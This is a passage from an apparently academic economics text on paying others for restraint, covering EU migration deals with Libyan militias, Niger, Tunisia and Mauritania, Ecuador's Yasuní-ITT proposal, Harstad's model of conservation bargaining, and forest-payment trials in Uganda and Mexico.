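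Suppose that controlling a beach brings in 10 a year from smuggling, and a payer offers whoever controls it 15 a year to stop the smuggling. A rival that would not have fought for 10 may now fight for 15. The crackdown also takes income away from smaller smugglers who used the same beach and are armed too.

The threat of a takeover then makes the payee less reliable. Even with perfect detection, a 50% chance of losing the beach each year would double the smallest advance payment that works, from 11.1 to 22.2, because the militia may not be there to collect later payments. Paying more does not solve the problem, since a larger payment makes the beach more worth seizing. The payer could pay every group that might seize it, but this would cost more and give other groups a reason to arm themselves.

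The evidence from Sabratha is consistent with this mechanism but doesn't prove it. The brigade said, in Oman Observer's *Migrant smuggling crackdown triggers clashes*, that a rival militia harassed it because the end of smuggling was "bad for them", and that the clashes began when a Dabbashi cousin died at an Operations Room checkpoint. This account suggests that the fighting was more about lost income and a feud than about competition for Italian money. UCDP's entry describes the alleged payment as upsetting the local balance of power, and Al-Monitor (2017) called the battle a direct result of Italian interference. But armed groups in western Libya had been fighting each other since 2011, and there might have been a battle in Sabratha that autumn anyway.

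Martini and Megerisi find the same pattern in other coastal cities, where European funding made detention centres and patrols valuable enough to fight over. They also report that former smugglers on the official payroll held migrants in detention centres, extorted ransoms from their families and still arranged some crossings. This kind of defection does not show up in arrival figures, so a payer that tracks only those figures will keep paying for it.

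### Niger's law against smuggling

Most West Africans on their way to Libya passed through Agadez, a trading town on the edge of the Sahara. In May 2015, about a year and a half after 92 migrants died in the desert, Niger's parliament passed Law 2015-36, which made it a crime to carry migrants north from Agadez. Parliament acted under heavy pressure from the EU, according to DW's *Central Niger celebrates junta's repeal of migration law* (2023). Most of the passengers were citizens of West African states and had a right to travel within Niger.

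The European money came as aid rather than as a fee for each migrant stopped. Koenig's *The EU’s external migration policy* (2017) describes a new trust fund for Africa, planned at €3.6 billion, and a policy of "more for more" and "less for less", in which aid would depend on co-operation over migration. Niger, one of five priority countries, became one of the fund's largest recipients, and some of the money went straight into its national budget in return for reforms to policing and border control.

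Police began to enforce the law in mid-2016, and recorded traffic fell sharply. The International Organization for Migration (IOM) counted more than 330,000 people leaving Niger northwards in 2016 and roughly 70,000 in 2017. These counts are unreliable and tend to exaggerate the policy's effect, because IOM staff were stationed on the main roads and drivers responded to the law by avoiding them. The European Commission announced in December 2016 that monthly departures had fallen from 70,000 in May to 1,500 in November, but the IOM then found a database error and corrected the November figure to about 11,500.

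The new tracks ran far from wells and from military patrols that might have rescued people, and some drivers abandoned their passengers when they feared arrest. Forty-four people died in 2017 after their lorry broke down north of Agadez. Nobody knows how many others died, so nobody can say whether the law reduced deaths overall by discouraging journeys or increased them by making journeys more dangerous.

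The law's effect in Europe is also hard to see. Crossings from Libya were still rising in the first half of 2017, when Niger had been enforcing the law for about a year. Migrants often spent many months in Libya before boarding a boat, so some effect could have appeared later, but by then the coastguard and the militias were also stopping people.

### Who bore the cost in Agadez

Drivers, landlords, cooks and mechanics in Agadez had made their living openly from migration. An EU-funded scheme offered equipment for starting another business to people who left the trade. The equipment was worth about 1.5 million CFA francs, or €2,300, probably less than the fares from one full pick-up to Libya. More than 6,000 people registered, but by 2018 only a few hundred had received anything.

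The EU was therefore paying one group for a sacrifice that another group made. Ministers in Niamey, the capital, gained from the aid and gave up little, so restraint suited them. Drivers in Agadez received almost nothing and lost most of their income. This left many aggrieved people who were likely to support any politician who offered to legalise the trade again.

In July 2023 soldiers overthrew President Mohamed Bazoum. On 25 November the new ruler, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, signed an order that repealed the law and cancelled convictions under it. In a statement quoted in The EastAfrican's *Niger coup leader repeals law against migrant traffickers* (2023), the government objected that the law had ignored "the interests of Niger and its citizens". *Niger's Repeal of the 2015/36 Anti-Smuggling Law* (2024), from the Dutch research institute Clingendael, attributes the repeal partly to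 requests from community representatives in Agadez. The Mixed Migration Centre's *The criminalization of mobility in Niger* (2023) reports that some observers saw it as a way for the junta to push back against Europe.

A promise of this kind lasts only as long as the government that made it. Niger had changed its own criminal law, and any later ruler could change it back without breaking a treaty. A new regime also has a motive to do so, since it can win supporters by undoing an unpopular deal that paid the people it overthrew.

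The EU had largely stopped paying for restraint by the time the junta repealed the law in November. It had suspended its budget support and security co-operation four months earlier, within days of the coup. The EU had used the same aid to reward migration control and to support an elected government, so when it cut the aid to punish the coup, it also gave up its leverage over the desert route.

European officials feared a surge in arrivals, as France 24's *Niger’s repeal of migrant smuggling law prompts EU fears over curbing immigration* (2023) reported. Instead, arrivals on the central Mediterranean route fell by 60% in the first eleven months of 2024, to 62,000, according to Eunews. Controls on the coast may have stopped people whom Niger no longer stopped, or Niger's law may never have prevented many arrivals in Europe. If the coastal controls explain the fall, some of the enforcement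 the EU had paid for in Niger was redundant.

### Tunisia, Mauritania and the figures for 2026

By 2023 Tunisia had overtaken Libya as the main point of departure for Italy. That July the European Commission signed a memorandum with Tunisia that included about €105 million for border control and other migration work. In September more people landed on the Italian island of Lampedusa within a few days than live there. In October Tunisia's president, Kais Saied, sent back €60 million of EU money, which he called charity. Departures from Tunisia nevertheless fell steeply from that autumn, and in 2025, according to Frontex, more than 90% of arrivals on the route came from Libya.

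Frontex credited the 2024 decline in crossings to measures by the Tunisian and Libyan authorities, which is plausible. It is less clear that Europe's money bought those measures, because Saied had his own reasons to act. He had accused sub-Saharan migrants of plotting to change Tunisia's population. He also returned part of the payment while crossings continued to fall, so he may have been willing to stop the boats for less.

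The EU promised Mauritania €210 million in early 2024, mainly to reduce departures for Spain's Canary Islands. Arrivals in the islands reached a record of almost 47,000 that year. They fell to 17,788 in 2025, when Mauritania was arresting and expelling migrants in large numbers. The delay between the promise and the fall in arrivals makes some sense if the money first had to pay for patrols.

The table compares detections on four routes, using Frontex's *Preliminary data show irregular border crossings into EU down 37%* (2026) and the agency's later figures to the end of October.

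| Route | January–July 2025 | January–July 2026 | Change to July | Change to October |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Central Mediterranean | 36,656 | 16,454 | −55% | −55% |
| Eastern Mediterranean | 28,068 | 20,232 | −28% | −12% |
| Western Mediterranean | 8,175 | 11,217 | +37% | +21% |
| Western African (Canary Islands) | 11,575 | 4,682 | −60% | −13% |

The western Mediterranean figures do not include the estimated 80,000 people who crossed from Morocco into Ceuta, a Spanish territory in North Africa, in late July, according to allAfrica's *Thousands of West African migrants reach Spain's Canary Islands* (2026).

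A shift of crossings to Crete can explain only a small part of the decline on the central Mediterranean route. That route had about 32,000 fewer crossings in the first ten months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025, while arrivals on Crete and Gavdos up to late November exceeded the total for all of 2025 by about 5,000.

The last column shows how quickly the Canary Islands route changed, and arrivals were far higher in November. Spain's interior ministry recorded 15,754 that month, a monthly record, according to Telecinco's *Récord de llegadas irregulares en un mes en Canarias* (2026). That took the year's total to 29,081, up 73% on the same period of 2025. In July, the Mauritanian agreement would have looked successful.

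Mauritania does not seem to have defected. Its forces intercepted 3,187 people in ten days in late November (Moreno Pérez, *Mauritania intercepta 3.187 migrantes en diez días rumbo a Canarias*, 2026). At least 62 of the 102 boats that reached the island of El Hierro in October and early November had left from Senegal, further south, according to an El País analysis cited in Fakti's *A New Migrant Wave Puts Pressure on the Canary Islands* (2026). UNHCR also linked the surge in arrivals to renewed departures from Senegal and to the weather (Europa Press, *ACNUR relaciona el repunte de llegadas de migrantes a Canarias*, 2026). Other suggested causes are poor catches, which may have led fishermen to sell their boats, and the Youth Olympics in Senegal, which may have drawn police away from the beaches. Many of these passengers were starting from home, so they may not have changed route at all.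 The effect on Spain is the same, because a payment to Mauritania does not cover departures from Senegal.

The EU's migration commissioner, Magnus Brunner, has credited agreements with partner countries for the overall decline in crossings in 2026, and Frontex also cites such co-operation. But Frontex's *Irregular border crossings down 40% in Q1 2026* (2026) names poor weather as a key cause early in the year. Crossings also fell by 44% up to July on the eastern land border, where the EU has no comparable deal with Belarus or Russia. That border is a poor comparison because it has its own fences and guards, but it shows that crossings can fall by almost half without a payment.

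Statistical evidence is another reason for caution. A preliminary study by several of the researchers who later examined the Turkish deal, *Externalization Policies and their Impacts on Migrant and Refugee Flows to Europe* (Jaulin, Mesnard and colleagues, 2020), found that bilateral agreements on taking back migrants did not reduce crossings by citizens of the countries that signed. Crossings were lower where countries had signed protocols to carry out EU-wide agreements, but the study suggests that those countries already had good relations with Europe and sent few migrants. The agreements with Tunisia and Mauritania offer aid for policing as well as returns, so the result does not show whether they worked.

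### When a temporary fall is worth buying

A payer may be right to pay even when it knows the payee will not last. Koenig argues that partnership payments probably cost less than receiving and integrating migrants, on which Germany alone was spending roughly €22 billion a year. Italy was spending about €35 a day, or nearly €13,000 a year, on each asylum seeker in its reception centres at the time of the disputed €5 million payment in Sabratha. That payment would have covered its cost by keeping about 400 people away for one year. Arrivals that August were some 17,000 lower than a year earlier, so Italy's treasury would have saved money even if the militia caused only a small part of the fall.

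Where payees change this quickly, rental is safer than a buyout, and the payer can offer the same terms to whoever takes over. A temporary fall in migration can give the payer time to build reception centres, open legal routes or strengthen its own border.

Such accounts leave out most of the people affected. They include neither the dead in Sabratha nor the migrants whom militias held for ransom, and the Libyan officials who criticised the payments in 2017 warned that militias would spend the money on weapons. Deaths in the central Mediterranean fell by about half between 2017 and 2018, but arrivals fell by about four-fifths, so each arrival in Italy came at a higher cost in lives. (The risk per attempt rose by less, because the coastguard returned many people to Libya, where they faced detention.)

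## Ecuador's offer to leave oil in the ground, and why buyers wait

In 2007 Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, offered to leave about a fifth of the country's known oil reserves underground if the rest of the world paid half of what the oil would earn. He asked for about $3.6 billion over 13 years. The oil lies beneath Yasuní National Park, in the Amazon, in the Ishpingo, Tambococha and Tiputini (ITT) fields. Few places have as many species, and two indigenous peoples, the Tagaeri and the Taromenane, live in the area in voluntary isolation.

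The price looked low. Ecuador's government calculated that burning ITT's roughly 850 million barrels of oil would release 407 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, so donors would have paid just under $9 a tonne and protected the forest as well. Replacement would have raised that price, because other oil producers would have pumped more to fill some of the gap. If they had filled half of it, donors would have paid about $18 for each tonne prevented.

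Ecuador also tried to reassure donors that it would keep its side of the deal. The UN Development Programme ran a trust fund for the money from 2010, and Ecuador promised donors certificates that it would have to repay if a later government drilled.

By August 2013 only about $13 million had reached the fund, less than 0.4% of the target, although donors had promised more. Correa cancelled the offer and complained that the world had failed Ecuador. Oil production in ITT began in 2016.

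Donors had several reasons for not paying. Germany's parliament had supported the idea, but in 2010 the development minister, Dirk Niebel, refused to pay a country for not doing something, partly because other oil producers might ask for the same. Some donors doubted that future presidents would honour the deal, and Correa himself kept a "Plan B" for drilling. The 2008 financial crisis had also left governments short of money.

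But even a donor who trusted Ecuador completely had a reason to wait. Nobody was producing oil in ITT between 2007 and 2013, so donors were already getting what Correa wanted them to pay for.

### The referendum of 2023

Ecuadorian campaigners then sought the same result without foreign money. In August 2023, after a ten-year legal fight, they won a national referendum on keeping ITT's oil in the ground, with 58.95% of the vote. The Constitutional Court had given the state one year to withdraw. Morales (2024) reported in *Gobierno de Ecuador cierra el primer pozo petrolero* that the government closed the first of the area's 247 wells in late August 2024, after that deadline had passed, and planned to close the rest over about five more years.

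In March 2025 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights also ordered Ecuador to stop oil operations in Block 43, the official name for the ITT concession, because they endangered the Tagaeri and Taromenane. Human Rights Watch's *Ecuador* (2026) reports that the government let production continue during 2025 and missed a September deadline to set up a commission to monitor people's movements in the area. The government had acknowledged in a 2024 report that the operations threatened both peoples' survival.

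In August 2026 the block had still not closed, and López asked in *Bloque 43-ITT* (2026) how much output Ecuador would lose when it did. The Waorani, whose ancestral land includes the park, were demanding that the government dismantle the oil block faster (La República, *Indígenas Waorani de Ecuador exigen cumplir con cierre de bloque petrolero*, 2026). They also marched through the Amazonian town of Puyo to mark the third anniversary of the vote (Amazon Watch, *Three Years After Ecuador’s Historic Yasuní Vote, the Oil Still Flows*, 2026).

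Donors who refused to pay because a later government might drill can cite this record. If a referendum and two courts could not make Ecuador stop, a promise to foreign donors might not have done so either. But the government received no money for complying with the referendum, and the state oil company had estimated that stopping would cost $13.8 billion over two decades. A government that had to repay $3.6 billion if it drilled would at least have had a financial reason not to.

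### Why the buyer waits

In *The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages*, Harstad (2012) finds that the bargain can fail even without most of the usual causes, including corruption, leakage and unenforceable contracts. He assumes that both sides know everything relevant and that a sale, once made, protects the forest for good.

In the model, a seller owns a forest and would gain M by consuming it (felling it or drilling under it). The buyer would then lose V, which is larger than M. M and V are total values, unlike the yearly g and H used earlier for the payee's gain and the payer's harm. Each year, the buyer first decides whether to buy the forest at a price P between M and V. If he does not, the seller decides whether to consume it. If she leaves it intact, both face the same choices the next year. As before, d is the discount factor.

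If there were only one year, the deal would go through. The seller would certainly fell the forest if it went unsold, so the buyer would pay P to avoid losing V.

With no final year, this reasoning no longer holds. If the seller expected the buyer to pay a good enough price next year, she would leave the forest standing. But then the buyer could safely put off paying. If the buyer never paid, the seller would fell the forest immediately, and a buyer who foresaw that would hurry to pay. Harstad calls something like this forest a "conservation good". Someone who wants the forest to exist can enjoy it while the owner keeps it, unlike a car, which he would have to buy to enjoy.

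The two sides' plans are therefore stable only if each side is unsure what the other will do, at least if the plans do not depend on the date. The buyer pays each year with a probability b that leaves the seller indifferent between felling and waiting, and the seller fells an unsold forest with a probability c that leaves the buyer indifferent between paying and waiting.

The seller can take M now. If she waits a year, she sells with probability b and can otherwise still fell the forest. She is indifferent when

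M = d[bP + (1 − b)M]

which gives

b = [M/(P − M)] · [(1 − d)/d]

The buyer can pay P now. If he waits, he loses V with probability c, and otherwise he can pay P next year, which costs him only dP in today's money. He is indifferent when

P = cV + (1 − c)dP

which gives

c = (1 − d)P/(V − dP)

Take M = 20, V = 100, P = 50 and d = 0.9. The seller's condition becomes 20 = 18 + 27b, so b is 0.074. The buyer's becomes 50 = 45 + 55c, so c is 0.091. In any year there is a 7.4% chance that the buyer pays and an 8.4% chance that he does not and the seller fells the forest. Otherwise, they wait another year. The chance that the forest eventually disappears is

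(1 − b)c/[1 − (1 − b)(1 − c)]

or about 53%, even though it is worth five times as much to the buyer as to the seller.

The two sides need not act at random if the forest can be divided. Instead, b can be the share that the buyer purchases each year and c the share that the seller fells, so that the forest shrinks until about 47% of it remains under protection. Harstad's ancient example is the legend of the Sibylline books, nine books of prophecy whose owner offered them to the last king of Rome. When the king refused her price, she burned three and asked the same price for the other six. He refused again, and she burned three more before he paid the full price for the last three.

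Harstad (2013), a later version of the paper, describes a modern case. Villagers in the Solomon Islands had agreed to protect dolphins in return for 2.4 million Solomon Islands dollars from the Earth Island Institute, an American conservation group. After receiving little of the money, they killed as many as 900 dolphins.

### What changes the odds

The table shows what happens to the example when one feature changes at a time. The price stays at 50 except in the last two rows, where the seller names it.

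| Case | Buyer pays, per year | Seller fells if unpaid, per year | Chance of losing the forest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original example | 7.4% | 9.1% | 53% |
| Felling worth 30 to the seller | 16.7% | 9.1% | 31% |
| Felling worth 10 to the seller | 2.8% | 9.1% | 76% |
| Forest worth 200 to the buyer | 7.4% | 3.2% | 29% |
| Seller names the price, forest worth 100 | 2.8% | 100% | 97% |
| Seller names the price, forest worth 200 | 1.2% | 100% | 99% |

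Oddly, a forest is safer when felling it is more profitable, because a more tempted seller will wait only if payment is more likely, so the buyer has to pay more often. The seller's position at the start of the game is worth M/d, so she gains about $1.11 from each extra dollar of M. This gives her a strong reason to build logging roads or find export markets for her timber, even if she would rather sell the forest than fell it. Similarly, Coase's rancher might buy extra cattle to be paid for removing them.

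The seller has no reason to make the forest more valuable to the buyer, because she still ends up with M/d. Valuing the forest for its own sake even harms her, since a buyer who knows she is reluctant to fell it can wait longer. Similarly, the more Correa spoke of Yasuní as a treasure, the less urgently donors needed to pay. His Plan B made his threat to drill more believable, but it also gave donors another reason to distrust him.

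A boycott of tropical timber can also backfire. It lowers M, so the seller is willing to keep waiting at a lower chance of a sale, and the buyer pays less often. The buyer benefits only if the boycott also lowers the price of the forest.

These effects of M are among the model's less intuitive predictions. A buyer who is indifferent between paying and waiting has no reason of his own to choose 16.7% rather than 7.4%, and a finance ministry seems unlikely to adjust its behaviour so precisely. However, Harstad (2011), the first version of the paper, obtains a similar result when the seller's gain from felling varies from year to year and the buyer cannot see it in advance. The seller then fells the forest whenever timber prices are high enough, and only the buyer's decision remains random.

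When the seller names the price, the more the buyer values the forest, the less likely it is to survive. Once he comes to negotiate, she can ask for as much as the forest is worth to him, so P rises to V. A buyer who expects this gains nothing by coming unless he is sure to lose the forest otherwise, so the seller fells any unsold forest. The forest therefore survives only if the buyer pays in the first year. He is less likely to do so when the forest is worth more to him, because the higher price makes the seller more willing to gamble on a sale, and a smaller chance of one is enough to keep her indifferent.

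### Why more buyers don't help

Yasuní had dozens of possible donors. In Harstad's model, a forest that benefits ten countries is harder to save than a forest that benefits one. Each potential buyer hopes that another will pay, so each is willing to pay only if the danger of felling is greater. The seller therefore fells faster, while the chance that somebody pays stays the same, because it depends only on what keeps the seller indifferent between felling and waiting.

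The paper works this out for buyers and sellers who can act at any moment rather than once a year. With M = 20, P = 50 and V = 100 for each buyer, the rate of felling is a third higher with two buyers than with one, and 60% higher with ten. The chance of losing the forest rises from 60% with one buyer to 67% with two and 71% with ten, even though ten buyers together value the forest ten times as much as one does.

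In the 2012 version, Harstad added that the country most likely to pay is one that values the forest relatively little, because buyers who value it more would otherwise rush to buy. He saw support for this in Norway, one of the few countries then paying for tropical forests on a significant scale. But in the 2013 version he argued that having several active buyers is unstable. If one becomes slightly more likely to pay, the others do best to stop paying, which leaves a single payer. Where the two sides bargain over a yearly rent, that payer is the country that values the forest most. Norway's payments fit this prediction as well, so they cannot show which version is right.

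Buyers could agree to buy jointly, or they could assign each forest to one country to protect. A joint buyer has more to lose, so at a given price the seller cuts down the forest more slowly. But if the seller can set the price, she will charge the group for its combined benefit, and the buyers would do better to assign each forest to one country.

### When the problem disappears

The model's pessimistic result depends heavily on how the two sides set the price. At any price above M/d, the buyer is indifferent between paying and walking away, so he gains nothing from the deal. A buyer with even a little bargaining power would insist on gaining something. Harstad's 2011 version shows that the price then falls to M/d, or 22.2 in the example, so the buyer pays at once and the forest survives.

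This solution also requires a single buyer, no cost of approaching the seller, and a seller who does not respond to failed talks by felling sooner. Suppose the two sides have equal bargaining power, but the buyer must spend something to start negotiations, perhaps on persuading a sceptical parliament. Once the buyer has spent it, the seller can charge more, because the buyer will not want to have wasted it. The price becomes 20 plus the cost of starting talks, and the buyer delays again if that cost is above 2.2. If it is 5, the buyer comes forward in only 44% of years.

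How the seller reacts to failed talks matters more. If she fells the forest whenever negotiations break down, equal bargaining power produces a price halfway between M and V, or 60. The chance of losing the forest is then 69%, higher than in the original example. Harstad's main 2013 model assumes that she fells it, on the grounds that this is a reasonable response for a seller who gains nothing by waiting. But waiting would be equally reasonable, so the model's conclusion depends partly on a choice the theory doesn't determine.

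None of the three conditions held for Yasuní. There were many donors, each had to win political support at home, and Correa turned to drilling when the fundraising failed. So the model fits the case reasonably well, although a single failure cannot confirm it. The donors' distrust of Ecuador alone might have been enough to prevent the deal.

A deadline can also stop the buyer from waiting. Suppose the buyer will consider paying only once every nine years. In the example, a sale at 50 in nine years is worth 19.4 to the seller today, slightly less than the 20 she gets from felling, so she will fell the forest unless the buyer pays now. He knows this, so he pays. But if he lets the date pass, both would rather set a new one for next year than lose the forest. Correa repeatedly extended his early deadlines for donors, who must have learned that they could safely miss one.

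The buyer's freedom to stay away is just as important. If the seller could make him negotiate, the model predicts immediate agreement.

### Renting a forest or buying it

Ecuador proposed something close to a buyout, but the state would still have been able to drill for the oil. Most international forest payments are rentals instead. Under REDD, a UN-backed framework for rewarding countries that reduce deforestation, funders such as Norway pay for results already achieved. Norway's contract with Guyana valued each hectare of avoided clearing at about $500, based on $5 per tonne of carbon dioxide.

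Renting does not solve the waiting problem, because a buyer who expects the forest to survive this year can skip this year's rent. Suppose the example's price of 50 becomes a yearly rent of 5, which costs the same if paid forever. The buyer then pays in 44% of years, and in each of the other years the seller fells the forest with a probability of 9.1%. The overall risk is 5% a year, so the forest will almost certainly be felled eventually. For roughly the first 12 years, the forest is still more likely to survive than if it were for sale, because the buyer is more likely to pay in any given year. After that, it is more likely to have survived if it was for sale, because once bought it is no longer at risk.

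The advantage of renting is that the owner continues to guard the forest. A foreign buyer would have to police illegal logging from far away and might worry that the host government would take the land back. Harstad (2016), published in the *Journal of Economic Theory*, concludes that a lease is better than a sale if and only if the seller would gain a lot from consuming the forest and protecting it would be expensive for the buyer. Earlier versions also required that the buyer place a low value on the forest, but the published abstract doesn't mention this condition. Harstad uses the result to explain why governments buy land for national parks at home but rent conservation abroad.

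Both sides are more likely to prefer a lease to a sale when the lease is long, because the buyer then has fewer occasions to fail to renew. The 2013 version's formula gives how much more protection must cost the buyer than the seller, valued over all future years, for both to prefer a lease to a sale at a price of 50. In the example, the difference must be 250 for a one-year lease, which is more than the forest is worth to the buyer. It falls to 40 for a five-year lease, 15 for ten years and about 4 for twenty.

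All this assumes that a sale is final. Ecuador's failure to carry out its own referendum suggests that a buyer who pays the full price up front for a state's natural resources may, in practice, only be renting them.

### The Tropical Forest Forever Facility

The largest current attempt to rent forests is the Tropical Forest Forever Facility, an investment fund that Brazil launched at the UN climate conference in Belém in November 2025. Governments and philanthropists are supposed to put in $25 billion, which would help the fund borrow another $100 billion from private investors. The fund would invest the money, mostly in bonds from developing countries, pay its investors, and give what is left to countries that keep their tropical forests.

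A participating country would receive about $4 a year for each hectare of standing forest. For every hectare it cleared, it would lose the payment on at least 100 others, or $400. Countries that lose more than 0.5% of their forest a year would get nothing.

This design removes part of Harstad's problem. Once the fund has its capital, donors don't have to decide each year whether a payment is necessary. A country that protects its forest can expect payment by formula, so it doesn't need to threaten the forest to attract a buyer. Unlike a scheme that rewards only reductions in deforestation from a high baseline, the fund also pays for forests that nobody was about to fell. This weakens additionality, but it also gives countries less reason to build roads into a forest to make their restraint worth buying.

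Governments now wait at an earlier stage, when they decide whether to put in capital. Pledges at the Belém conference came to about $6.7 billion, roughly a quarter of the $25 billion target. Brazil and Indonesia, which own much of the forest, promised $1 billion each, while Britain, which helped design the fund, promised nothing. Norway made the largest pledge, about $3 billion in loans, but only if others committed roughly $10 billion by the end of 2026 and its own share stayed at or below a fifth. This condition makes it harder for other governments to let Norway pay alone, but it also means that their delay can hold up Norway's money.

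Even a fully funded facility would not guarantee its payments, because they depend on investment returns and investors are paid before forest countries. If developing countries defaulted on their bonds in a financial crisis, payments could shrink just when governments most needed income from timber and farmland. In Harstad's model the seller conserves because she expects to be paid, so doubts about future payments would make felling more likely.

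The rent may also be too low. A penalty of $400 a hectare will deter clearing where the land is poor or remote, but good soya land can be worth several times that. Once a country expects to exceed the 0.5% limit, further clearing that year costs it nothing.

The fund would pay national governments, but the people who clear the forest are mostly ranchers, farmers and loggers. Governments would have to pass on at least 20% of the money to indigenous peoples and local communities, many of whom already protect their forests. The effect of the rest would depend on whether governments spent it on policing the people who clear land or paying them to stop.

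## Paying landowners in Uganda and Mexico not to cut trees

Some programmes pay forest owners rather than governments. The best evidence that this can work comes from western Uganda, where lotteries decided which villages would be offered payments. Uganda lost 2.7% of its forest a year between 2005 and 2010, the third-highest rate in the world. About 70% of the forest belonged to private owners, who cleared it for crops or sold the trees to timber and charcoal dealers.

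### The Ugandan trial

In *Cash for carbon*, Jayachandran, de Laat and colleagues (2017) selected 121 villages with private forest owners. Public lotteries assigned 60 villages to the programme, and the other 61 served as the comparison group. Because the assignment was random, any difference in tree loss between the groups would probably be due to the offer of payment.

From 2011 to 2013, a Ugandan charity, the Chimpanzee Sanctuary and Wildlife Conservation Trust, offered owners 70,000 shillings ($28) a year for each hectare of forest they left standing. Owners had to enrol all their primary forest, so they could not take money for one patch while felling another. The charity sent monitors to make spot checks for fresh clearing and paid owners at the end of each year. Owners who broke the contract lost that year's payment and any later ones but faced no other penalty.

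The researchers measured tree cover separately, using satellite images with pixels smaller than the crown of a mature tree. The images showed where single trees had been felled as well as where whole plots had been cleared. The second set was taken, on average, a year and a half into the programme, when owners could still lose money by cutting trees.

By then the unpaid villages had lost 9.1% of their tree cover and the paid villages 4.2%. The programme had saved about 5.5 hectares per village.

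Only 32% of owners in the paid villages signed up, although signing did not commit them to anything. Most of the others had not heard of the programme, did not understand it, or missed the day when the charity collected contracts. Some suspected a plot to take their land. According to the charity's records, 88% of those who enrolled kept their forest.

Only a third of owners enrolled, yet the estimated loss of trees fell by half. That estimate is imprecise, and the true reduction may have been closer to a third. The owners who enrolled may also have been planning to cut more trees than average. Some owners who had not enrolled wrongly believed that they had, so they may have cut fewer trees too.

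The programme achieved so much partly because it did not mainly attract owners who would have kept their trees anyway. Jayachandran and colleagues used the unpaid villages to predict how much each owner in the paid villages would have cleared without payment, and found that this predicted clearing was unrelated to who enrolled. They also calculated that if the same share of owners had enrolled, but all of them had been those least likely to clear, the programme would have saved no trees, even if every payee had complied.

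The researchers looked for leakage in several ways. They measured whole villages, so their results included any cutting that owners moved to other plots or left to neighbours who had not enrolled. If owners near government forest reserves had spared their own trees and cut the state's instead, the programme would have appeared more effective there, but it did not. Unpaid villages close to paid ones did not lose more trees than those further away, and timber dealers did not visit unpaid villages more often than paid ones. However, Uganda's timber and charcoal markets are national, and the programme was too small to have changed prices much. A national programme might raise prices, which would encourage cutting elsewhere.

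The programme harmed some people it did not pay. In villages where owners were not paid, 43% of them let others gather firewood in their forest, and the programme lowered that share by 17 percentage points. Those who lost access were often poorer neighbours with no forest of their own.

### Why most owners complied

Most owners had little to gain from cutting. The average owner had earned $44 from timber products in the year before the trial, while the payment for an average holding of two hectares was $56. But 71% of owners had earned nothing from timber, and the rest had earned $151 on average. Owners with valuable trees or good farmland had reason to refuse the offer, and some of them refused it.

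Payment after inspection was especially important because the programme lasted only two years, and in the final year owners had no later payments to lose. If the charity had paid for that year in advance, owners could have taken the money and still felled their trees. With payment at the end, an owner who could earn $44 by cutting or $56 by holding back earns more on average by complying if the chance of detection is at least 79%. That threshold is high, but a monitor who arrives weeks after a tree is felled can still see the damage.

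It also helped that the programme paid many small landowners. An owner with two hectares did not have the leverage over the charity that Turkey's president had over the EU, and the programme lost very little if one owner broke the agreement. The disadvantage was the cost of dealing with so many people. Jayachandran and colleagues estimate that administering the programme on a larger scale would cost more than the payments themselves.

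### After the payments ended

The World Bank's *Evaluating the permanence of forest conservation following the end of payments* (2018), written by a team that included several of the trial's researchers, used satellite images from December 2016, three years after the last payments. Owners had gone back to cutting trees. Since 2011, tree cover had fallen by 46.6% in the unpaid villages and by 37.4% in the formerly paid villages.

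The formerly paid villages had therefore not caught up. The estimated gap had widened from 4.9 to 9.2 percentage points, although the researchers could not rule out that it had stayed the same. The later result is less certain than the original one because the difference is not statistically significant when measured in hectares with the full set of controls.

A separate study of 268 owners, *Payment for environmental services to reduce deforestation* (2023), had a similar result. Four years after the programme ended, former payees were no longer clearing less than other owners, but they had kept the forest they saved earlier. Some economists worry that payment can make people less willing to protect nature for free, so that once it stops they protect less than if they had never been paid. Vorlaufer and colleagues (2023), in *Payments for ecosystem services did not crowd out pro-environmental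 behavior*, found no such long-term effect in Uganda.

Even if owners eventually fell every tree they spared, the delay has some value for the climate. Jayachandran and colleagues used the US government's estimate that an extra tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2012 would do $39 of damage. They assumed that the damage from an extra tonne would grow by 1.9% for each year it was emitted later, and discounted future damage by 3% a year. Putting off a tonne by a year therefore reduces its cost in today's money by about 1.1%. They also assumed that carbon takes ten years on average to reach the air after a tree is felled. The value of delaying a tonne by n years is then

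$39 × r¹⁰ × (1 − rⁿ), where r = 1.019/1.03

which is $0.37 for one year, $0.74 for two and $1.11 for three. If the damage grew by 3% a year, as fast as the discount rate, delay would be worth nothing.

The programme cost $0.46 for each tonne of carbon dioxide emissions it delayed, of which $0.20 went to landowners. Whether it was worth the money depends on what landowners do after the payments end.

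| After payments end, owners… | Benefit per tonne | Cost per tonne | Benefit ÷ cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| immediately clear everything they had spared | $0.37 | $0.46 | 0.8 |
| clear faster than normal and catch up within four years | $1.11 | $0.46 | 2.4 |
| return to the normal rate and never catch up | $0.74 | $0.05 | 14.8 |

The cost in the last row is very low because, in that scenario, the programme also delays all later clearing by two years, so the same money is divided over far more carbon.

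The World Bank report concludes that the benefits were about 15 times the costs. This conclusion is too confident, because it assumes that the former payees will never catch up on the cutting they put off, and the images cover only the first three years. But if owners had been on course to catch up within four years, most of the gap should have closed by December 2016, and none of it had. The benefits were therefore probably more than 2.4 times the costs, under these assumptions about climate damage. Delaying the cutting helps chimpanzees less, because they still lose their habitat, and the report recommends continuing payments indefinitely where the aim is to protect wildlife or water.

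### Mexico and the cutting that moved

Mexico's national programme, which pays owners to protect forests that supply water, enrolled about 2.27 million hectares between 2003 and 2009. Owners sign five-year contracts, and each year officials check about half of the properties by satellite or in person. If they find clearing, they remove the cleared area from the programme and reduce the payment.

Landowners were not chosen by lottery, so Alix-Garcia, Shapiro and Sims (2012), in *Forest Conservation and Slippage*, compared land that entered in 2004 with land whose owners had applied unsuccessfully that year or joined in 2006. All these owners had wanted to take part, which reduces the risk of comparing people who had little use for cleared land with people who were keen to farm it. The researchers matched each enrolled parcel with the most similar comparison parcel in the same region and under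 the same type of ownership, based on size, slope, altitude, forest type, past clearing, and local roads, population and poverty.

This kind of matching cannot correct for unrecorded differences. Owners who planned to join in 2006 may also have kept their trees to qualify, which would make the programme look less effective than it was. As a check, Alix-Garcia and colleagues compared the later entrants with the rejected applicants and found little difference in how much forest the two groups cleared.

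The matched parcels lost 2.4% of their area between 2003 and 2006, and the programme roughly halved that loss. The proportional reduction was about the same as in Uganda, but because there was so little clearing to prevent, the programme saved only 1.2 hectares for every 100 enrolled.

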